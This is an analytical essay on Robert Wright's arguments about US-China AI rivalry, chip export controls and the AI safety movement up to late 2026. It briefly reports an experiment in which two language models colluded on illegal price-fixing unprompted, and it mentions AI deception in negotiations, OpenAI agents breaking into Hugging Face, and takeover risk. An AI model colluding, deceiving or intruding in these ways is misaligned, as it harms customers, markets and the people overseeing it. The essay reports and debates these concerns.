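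Many Americans also think that China's conduct justifies the rivalry. According to Bloggingheads.tv, the political scientist John Mearsheimer told Wright in April 2023 that China, unlike Russia, was a threat worth containing. In his conversation with Chivvis, Kahl cited Chinese malware in American infrastructure, a rapid nuclear build-up, and territorial claims that conflict with US commitments to its allies. He added that the United States had already tried engagement. In the 1990s and 2000s it brought China into the world economy in the hope of making it more liberal, but China became more authoritarian.

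Wright can answer the last point, because his plan does not require a liberal China. Cognitive Revolution reported that in 2026 he was still urging the United States to stop trying to remake other countries. Economic and scientific ties might show outsiders what Chinese laboratories were doing even if they did not change the Chinese government. Kahl's other complaints are harder for him to answer. Wright thought each side exaggerated the other's hostility, but some of the conflicts are real, and a détente would require someone to give way.

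There is good reason to think a cold war damages trust. The same issue of NonZero Newsletter summarised the views of Paul Heer, a former US intelligence officer for East Asia, who thought each government was blaming the other and waiting for it to concede first. The policy analyst Samm Sacks told Transformer about a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just after the Trump administration had published an AI plan that opened with a race for "global dominance". One Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it shows how hostility in one country can weaken advocates of restraint in the other.

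The conclusion also depends on China, since the United States cannot end a cold war by itself. Wright said that the same logic applied to Beijing but did not explain how to persuade it. The critic George Scialabba, reviewing Wright's 2026 book, thought the case for some international governance of AI was obviously right but doubted that this would matter, because the case for nuclear disarmament had been just as obvious 60 years earlier.

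### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Wright thought these export controls had deepened the cold war and made a global conversation about AI less likely. In *Blinken's China damage control*, Wright (2023) wrote that China naturally took the controls as a declaration of economic war. He noted that some people compared them to the American embargo on oil and other resources that led Japan to attack Pearl Harbor.

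In his May column Wright objected that the controls were "a long-term guarantee" that China would learn to make cutting-edge chips itself, and that they made war over Taiwan more likely. Taiwan's TSMC makes many of the world's most advanced chips, and an invasion might well destroy its factory. As long as China depends on those chips, it has a reason to keep the peace. If China cannot buy them, losing the factory would hurt it less, and it has more reason to want the chipmaking knowledge that would survive on the island.

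The reasoning about Taiwan is sound, but the effect may be small. Beijing's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry, and the risk of war with the United States probably deters China more than losing a supplier would. The danger would grow if Wright's prediction about Chinese chipmaking came true, because a self-sufficient China would not need Taiwan's factories.

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is China's main weakness and that the United States should exploit it. Kahl estimated that the United States led China by months in models and by years in chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. After the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, McGuire argued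 in *China's AI Chip Deficit* for keeping the controls. If advanced AI brings a decisive military advantage, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears, slowing a rival may be worth some damage to relations.

Some supporters of the controls also argue on safety grounds that a country with a comfortable lead could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. Wright was unconvinced when the host of Cognitive Revolution put this to him in 2026, and warned that a rival who expected to lose might bomb the leader's data centres. But the controls also pose a problem for him, because they slow one of the two leading countries, and he wrote in May 2023 that guiding AI wisely would probably mean slowing it.

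By 2026 Wright's prediction about Chinese industry looked partly right. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from about 95 percent before the controls, according to its chief executive, to about 40 percent in 2025. Analysts at the brokerage Bernstein expected it to fall to about 8 percent in 2026, and the Chinese company Huawei's share to rise to about 50 percent. By some measures Huawei's best chips were roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200. Beijing was already steering buyers towards Chinese chips when President Trump agreed to H200 sales, so lifting the controls may not reverse the push for Chinese chips that they provoked.

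Market share in China, however, doesn't measure how many chips the country can make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *Jensen Huang is back* that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was running at 98 percent of capacity in November 2026 and that some buyers faced waits of more than a year.

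Wright treated the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment as a single policy, but they have different effects. A ban on chips creates customers for Chinese chipmakers, while a ban on equipment makes it harder for those companies to supply them. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, opposed broad chip bans because they hasten China's rise, but supported the equipment controls that the United States had arranged with Japan and the Netherlands. One can therefore accept Wright's first objection and still support some controls.

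Chinese companies had been getting round the chip limits by renting roughly 30 percent of their AI computing power abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to provide Chinese clients with significant computing power. "It sets everyone back in China," said Martin Lau, the president of Tencent. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans. The rule slowed Chinese companies but gave them more reason to become independent. Kok and colleagues also reported that it was turning home-grown chips from a back-up plan into a priority.

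Chinese models improved throughout this period. In November 2025 Kahl thought the best were probably six months behind the leading American models, down from one or two years not long before. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) described Chinese laboratories as steadily catching up with their rivals, though the new restrictions might slow them. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cited a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. The controls plainly did not stop China from catching up, though they may have slowed it.

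Wright overstated his prediction by using the word "guarantee", since Chinese factories still cannot meet domestic demand, but he was right that the controls could only delay China. His argument implies that the best use of that delay would be to agree on rules with China, yet the controls give Beijing a reason to refuse. Washington could also offer to relax them in return for inspections. Tencent's reaction suggests that such an offer would still be valuable to China, though it will become less so as Huawei's output grows.

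## Wright and the AI safety movement, July 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Wright began discussing these questions with people in the AI safety movement, the researchers, institutes and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. That month, in *AI and Existential Risk* (Wright, 2023), he and Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture discussed Leahy's distrust of AI companies and the risks of letting anyone download a powerful model. In October, in *Is AI Evolving into an Existential Threat?* (Wright, 2023), he and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety discussed whether safe AI was possible without international cooperation. Wright kept talking to safety advocates for the next three years. He came to take their fears more seriously, but also to think that many of them were wrong about China.

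### Taking the doomers seriously

Wright first discussed AI takeover with Yudkowsky in 2010 and found him annoyingly sure of himself. Wright asked why an AI would seek power, since people's appetite for it comes from their evolutionary history. He was still asking much the same question in March 2023. In June 2026 he told Liron Shapira, a podcaster and Pause AI campaigner, that he was no longer satisfied with his old dismissal. In *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, Shapira records him saying that he had looked for a decisive refutation of Yudkowsky's arguments and could not find one.

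He also credited Yudkowsky with working out, "just about alone", some general principles of how intelligent systems pursue goals. One is that such a system may discover that power or deception helps it achieve its goals. Wright thought that experiments had since supported this "to an impressive extent". In one, researchers told two language models to each run a company and maximise its profit. The companies sold similar products, and the models could communicate. They arrived at a price-fixing scheme that would break antitrust law. Price-fixing is far less extreme than seizing power, but nobody had told the models to collude.

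Wright's other reason for worry was that customers will want some deception. He would not want an AI agent negotiating his book contract to tell the publisher that nobody else had made an offer.

Wright was still much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He put the chance of human extinction within 100 years at "probably closer to 5% than 0", which Shapira thought low. Wright replied that a 1 in 20 chance should be enough to make people pay attention. He was far more worried about disasters that left survivors. He wished he could put the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe within the century below 50%, but wasn't sure he could, and he found it "disturbingly likely" that life would be dystopian within about eight years. He offered no calculation for these figures, so they are more useful as a guide to his priorities than as forecasts.

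Wright had defended campaigners for a pause before he gave these estimates. He called his May 2024 conversation with Shapira *In Defense of AI Doomerism* (Wright, 2024), and part of it covered why the Pause AI movement matters. In 2026 he told Shapira that he could support a temporary halt to large training runs, with enough transparency to stop Americans from suspecting that China was secretly continuing them. When Shapira suggested a treaty that allowed airstrikes on violators, Wright worried that such enforcement could itself be destabilising.

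He added that change would continue "at a brisk pace" during a pause, because people would still find uses for the AI they already had. This should reassure anyone who fears losing the benefits of AI.

### Whether talk of doom crowds out other harms

In *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* (Wright, 2025), Wright and Shapira discussed whether doomerism was crowding out other worries about AI. The same question applies to Wright's own book, *The God Test*. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out that more of the book is about rogue AI than about people who misuse AI, although misuse is the less speculative danger.

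Wright agreed. He had given rogue AI more space because readers need more persuading about it, and the balance of coverage did not reflect his near-term concerns. He was more confident that AI would disrupt jobs, families, friendships and national security, and he wanted people to focus on that first. When companies object that regulation would slow them down, he would like to answer that this is "a feature, not a bug".

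His explanation is reasonable, but readers often judge a danger's importance by how much they hear about it. The safety movement has the same problem whenever it argues at length for its least familiar claim. Wright also said that most of the scepticism he met came from the left, where some of his friends dismissed warnings of takeover as a way to sell stock. For those readers, talk of doom may discredit the more ordinary warnings as well as distract from them. Wright himself, however, came to take takeover seriously without losing interest in jobs or misuse.

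### Safety advocates and the race with China

In 2023, Wright's complaint about the extinction statement was its wording. By November 2024, his larger complaint was how quickly hostility to China was spreading among people who worked on AI. He had just written an essay about Anthropic's and Meta's decisions to work with the US military. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, he told the host, Nathan Labenz, that Anthropic's decision surprised people because they had assumed a company so concerned about safety must be dovish.

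Wright thought they would have known better if they had read the foreign policy passages of *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Labenz's summary of the plan, democracies would work together to gain a decisive advantage in AI and isolate their adversaries, who would eventually have to accept a deal. Wright objected that describing world politics as an existential struggle between democracies and autocracies was a self-fulfilling prophecy.

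Labenz had just come back from an AI conference in Berkeley, where he found the hawkish view of China dominant. One explanation he had heard was that Democrats and Republicans in Washington blocked each other on most subjects but agreed on getting ahead of China, so people who wanted anything done presented it as a way to do that. At the conference he had also taken part in a war game set in 2027, in which the United States and China went to war even though the AI systems were fairly benign. A war game is poor evidence of what governments would do, but this one illustrates a danger that better-behaved AI would not remove.

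Wright returned to the subject in May 2025. In *OpenAI and the AI Arms Race* (Wright, 2025), he and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI (Bloggingheads.tv, 2025), discussed whether it was smart to stifle China's AI development. One part of their talk was titled "Dario Amodei's geopolitical naivete". In June 2026 Wright told Rozenshtein that he thought "most of the influential people" in AI safety were China hawks. He cited no survey to support this, though it fits what Labenz saw in Berkeley.

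He thought these people had failed to examine an important premise, that China would use superintelligence to impose its system of government on everyone else. He suspected that Americans were projecting their own habits onto China. He said a Martian looking at the two countries would see that China had not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States had done so at least once per president on average.

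The comparison is a useful check on American assumptions, but it is weak evidence of how China would use a decisive lead in AI. China has been weaker than the United States throughout that period and may have held back for that reason. Wright answers that he does not want either country to dominate, which is a good response.

Wright's criticism of Amodei became harsher in March 2026. Amodei had refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's model Claude without restriction in fully autonomous weapons. But the Washington Post reported that Claude had helped select targets for the American attack on Iran, a war Wright considered illegal. In NonZero Newsletter's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, he wrote that if Amodei really believed the US military was devoted to meeting existential threats, he was "too naive" to run a big AI company. He said this applied about equally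 to the heads of OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Mutually assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a way to keep the AI race from ending in war. In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright explained its central idea and why he doubted it.

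The reasoning starts from the belief that AI will improve so fast near the threshold of superintelligence that a country a few months ahead could utterly dominate its rivals. A government that saw a rival approaching this point might therefore sabotage its data centres with a cyberattack, or do something more violent. If both governments expect this, each has a reason not to seek clear dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors named the idea after mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each expects to be destroyed in return.

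Wright thought the comparison failed because "the rules of the game are fuzzier". A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but governments may disagree about whether a new data centre or a trade restriction is a bid for dominance. Deterrence would work only if each government understood what the other found threatening, and he thought the United States had historically been very bad at this. As an example, he suspected that the chip export controls, which all three co-authors supported, frightened China more than American policymakers realised.

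In April 2026 he added another difference in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (Wright, 2026). A country can tell where a missile came from, but it usually can't clearly tell where a cyberattack came from, so the attacker has less reason to fear retaliation. A government might also mistake an ordinary computer failure for the start of an attack and strike back.

Hendrycks could reply that sabotage is much less destructive than nuclear war, so countries could survive a few mistakes and learn each other's limits. That is plausible for small cyberattacks, but less reassuring if the target is a chip factory in Taiwan and both sides have nuclear weapons.

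Wright uses the same paper's explanation of why a country that is falling behind might strike first in his own case against the race. He can do this without contradiction because a threat of sabotage may be real enough to start a war but too vague to prevent one. Wang's record also suggests that restraint would be hard to establish. Transformer reported that he ran a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "America Must Win the AI War" the day after he attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

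### Anthropic's plan to build a lead

Labenz made the best case for Anthropic's strategy in these conversations. In June 2026 he told Wright on Cognitive Revolution how he understood Anthropic's thinking, and he invited anyone at the company to correct him. In his account, people there think that making AI safe will be very hard, and that humans probably cannot do it without help from powerful AI. They also think that AI systems will at some point overtake their makers, and that managing that change well will take time. A developer with a long lead would have that time, and could use its best systems to help make the next ones safe. Labenz thought people at Anthropic expected to gain perhaps three to six months this way, in 2028 or 2029, and he did not like the odds.

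Wright replied that a rival might bomb the leader's data centres. The rival's reason to attack would be strongest just when the leader was slowing down to work on safety. He also thought the plan relied on too many assumptions about how well the safety work would go. He admitted that his own plan, a rapprochement with China, was a long shot too. But if every route is so delicate, he said, it makes more sense to slow down than to speed up.

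He also thought that a race could bring about the authoritarianism Amodei wants to prevent. Rapid advances would cause social disorder, people are more willing to accept an authoritarian leader when events seem out of control, and AI would give that leader effective tools.

The size of the lead is another problem. In April 2026 Wright cited an estimate that the United States was seven months ahead of China. A slowdown of three to six months would use up much of that lead, and Anthropic would also need its American competitors to slow down or fall well behind. The strategy does have one advantage over Wright's. It does not require China's consent, so a lead might still provide some time if negotiations failed.

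Wright's frustration grew when Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company said a slowdown or pause might one day be needed and proposed to study what that would require. Wright credited Anthropic with raising the subject and with its safety research, but he could not understand why a company that had predicted this moment for years had no plan for it. He told Lichtenberg that Amodei's idea of an existential race was a "suicidal ideology", though he considered Amodei more sincere than most. Anthropic declined to comment.

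Labenz answered part of this complaint by saying that researchers had worked for years on ways to verify a slowdown, including chips that would report their location and whether they were training a model or only running one. Hopes of government support for such schemes were higher before Trump won the 2024 election. Wright's criticism is therefore fairer when aimed at Anthropic's leaders, who could have paid for more of this work, than at the field as a whole.

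### The movement's own thinking about geopolitics

Others besides Wright supported international cooperation on AI, although Scialabba called NonZero Newsletter "a lone, sane voice" for it. Hendrycks had called for cooperation in 2023 and later co-wrote the paper from which Wright drew one of his best arguments. In September 2025, Wright and the AI researcher David Krueger discussed the safety movement's "international cooperation gap" in *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse* (Wright, 2025). According to Bloggingheads.tv, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, argued for naming and shaming people who fuel the race while understanding its perils. Effective altruists, who overlap heavily with the movement, have also criticised careless talk about US-China competition.

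American and Chinese safety advocates are also in direct contact. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten named Concordia AI, an organisation based in China and Singapore, as one of the main links between them.

Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States can adopt safety rules and stay ahead, because it has a large advantage in computing power and the rules would slow its companies only mildly. This argument may persuade more people in Washington than Wright's, because someone who wants to beat China can accept it. But it supports only modest rules, because a long pause would reduce the American advantage. It also gives China no reason to slow down, since it relies on the United States staying ahead.

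Safety advocates did think about geopolitics. Wright's criticism is stronger if narrowed to the claim that many of the most influential advocates accepted the race and looked for a safe way to win it. He and Elmore discussed why in July 2026, in *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe* (Wright, 2026).

### *The God Test*

Wright published *The God Test* on 23 June 2026. The title refers partly to the chance that people will build a superintelligence with godlike powers. He told Rozenshtein that it mainly refers to the kind of test God sets in the Bible, where people can be saved but only if they behave better. The New Republic described the test as whether people can put together a sufficiently global strategy to bring a kindly god into existence.

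The book returns to the argument of his 2023 Washington Post essay. Its main target is what Wright calls "But China!", the claim that the United States cannot regulate AI or slow it down because it has to beat China. Kuo, in *But China!*, describes this as the talking point Wright thinks is most likely to mislead people. Wright answers, as he did in 2023, that the dangers cross borders. In a passage he quoted in *The future arrived this week* (Wright, 2026), these dangers include destructive AI agents and viruses, both biological and digital, made with AI's help.

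Two of his older ideas, cognitive empathy and organic transparency, are supposed to make the necessary agreements possible. As an example of a lack of cognitive empathy, he cited to Rozenshtein Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, who had criticised Trump for not rebuking Beijing over its treatment of its neighbours. Wright said the Chinese would have laughed at a rebuke from a country that had just invaded Venezuela.

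Wright gave Labenz an example of how ordinary contact brings organic transparency. He said that during the Cold War Americans could be fairly sure France and Britain were not planning anything against them, partly because so many people travelled and did business between the countries. But France and Britain were already allies of the United States, and that friendship may explain the openness at least as well as the reverse.

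Wright asks for more in the book than he did in 2023. He now wants a "true global community" with new norms as well as treaties, because existing treaties often lack enforcement and tend to weaken over time. He prefers "global governance" to "world government" and wants power to stay as decentralised as possible, because he worries that a totalitarian government of the whole planet would have no outside rivals.

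Rozenshtein objected that even the most extreme hawks would like to cooperate with China if they could, but they doubt that any institution could guarantee that China would not cheat. Wright answered that people would first have to overcome the biases that make them see their own nation as right and its adversary as wrong. His answer explains why agreement is difficult but not how a government could detect cheating. Overcoming these biases would also be slow, and Wright thinks that society may have only about eight years.

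### The diplomacy of 2026

Wright saw some signs of progress in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company shared it only with selected firms. He hoped the announcement would be a "near miss" that made people take international governance seriously without anyone getting hurt. Trump's summit in Beijing then led to a formal US-China dialogue on AI safety. Wright understood that it dealt mainly with cybersecurity, but he expected it to widen if the two governments could keep it going.

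In July Wright was pleased to find a hawk, the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris, making part of his case. NonZero Newsletter's *The coming US-China rapprochement* describes Harris's reasoning. Harris argued that nobody knows how to stop people from getting round a model's safeguards, so the American government needs time to examine powerful models before their release. China could use any delay to catch up, so the United States must either agree on a verifiable treaty with China or disrupt Chinese AI development by means short of open war. Harris thought a treaty would be very hard to verify but had to be considered.

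Wright welcomed the argument but thought such "surgical collaboration" between hostile countries would not be enough. Harris's position is still a problem for Wright, because it shows that a person can come to favour a treaty without first becoming friendlier to China.

That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and prominent people in AI signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Wright and Elmore discussed whether the letter asked for too little. In August, Wright and Krueger discussed in *The AI Safety Vibe Shift* (Wright, 2026) whether a global pause was even possible.

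Governments had agreed on much less by the end of November. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Sharing alerts would give countries a little of the transparency Wright wants, but neither the United States nor China signed, and he thinks coordination has to start with those two.

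The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, came closer to Wright's position two weeks later. Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026) that he wanted a global framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight. This was only an appeal, and a year is very little time for a treaty. The dialogue between Washington and Beijing is much narrower, but it includes the two governments whose consent a framework would most need.
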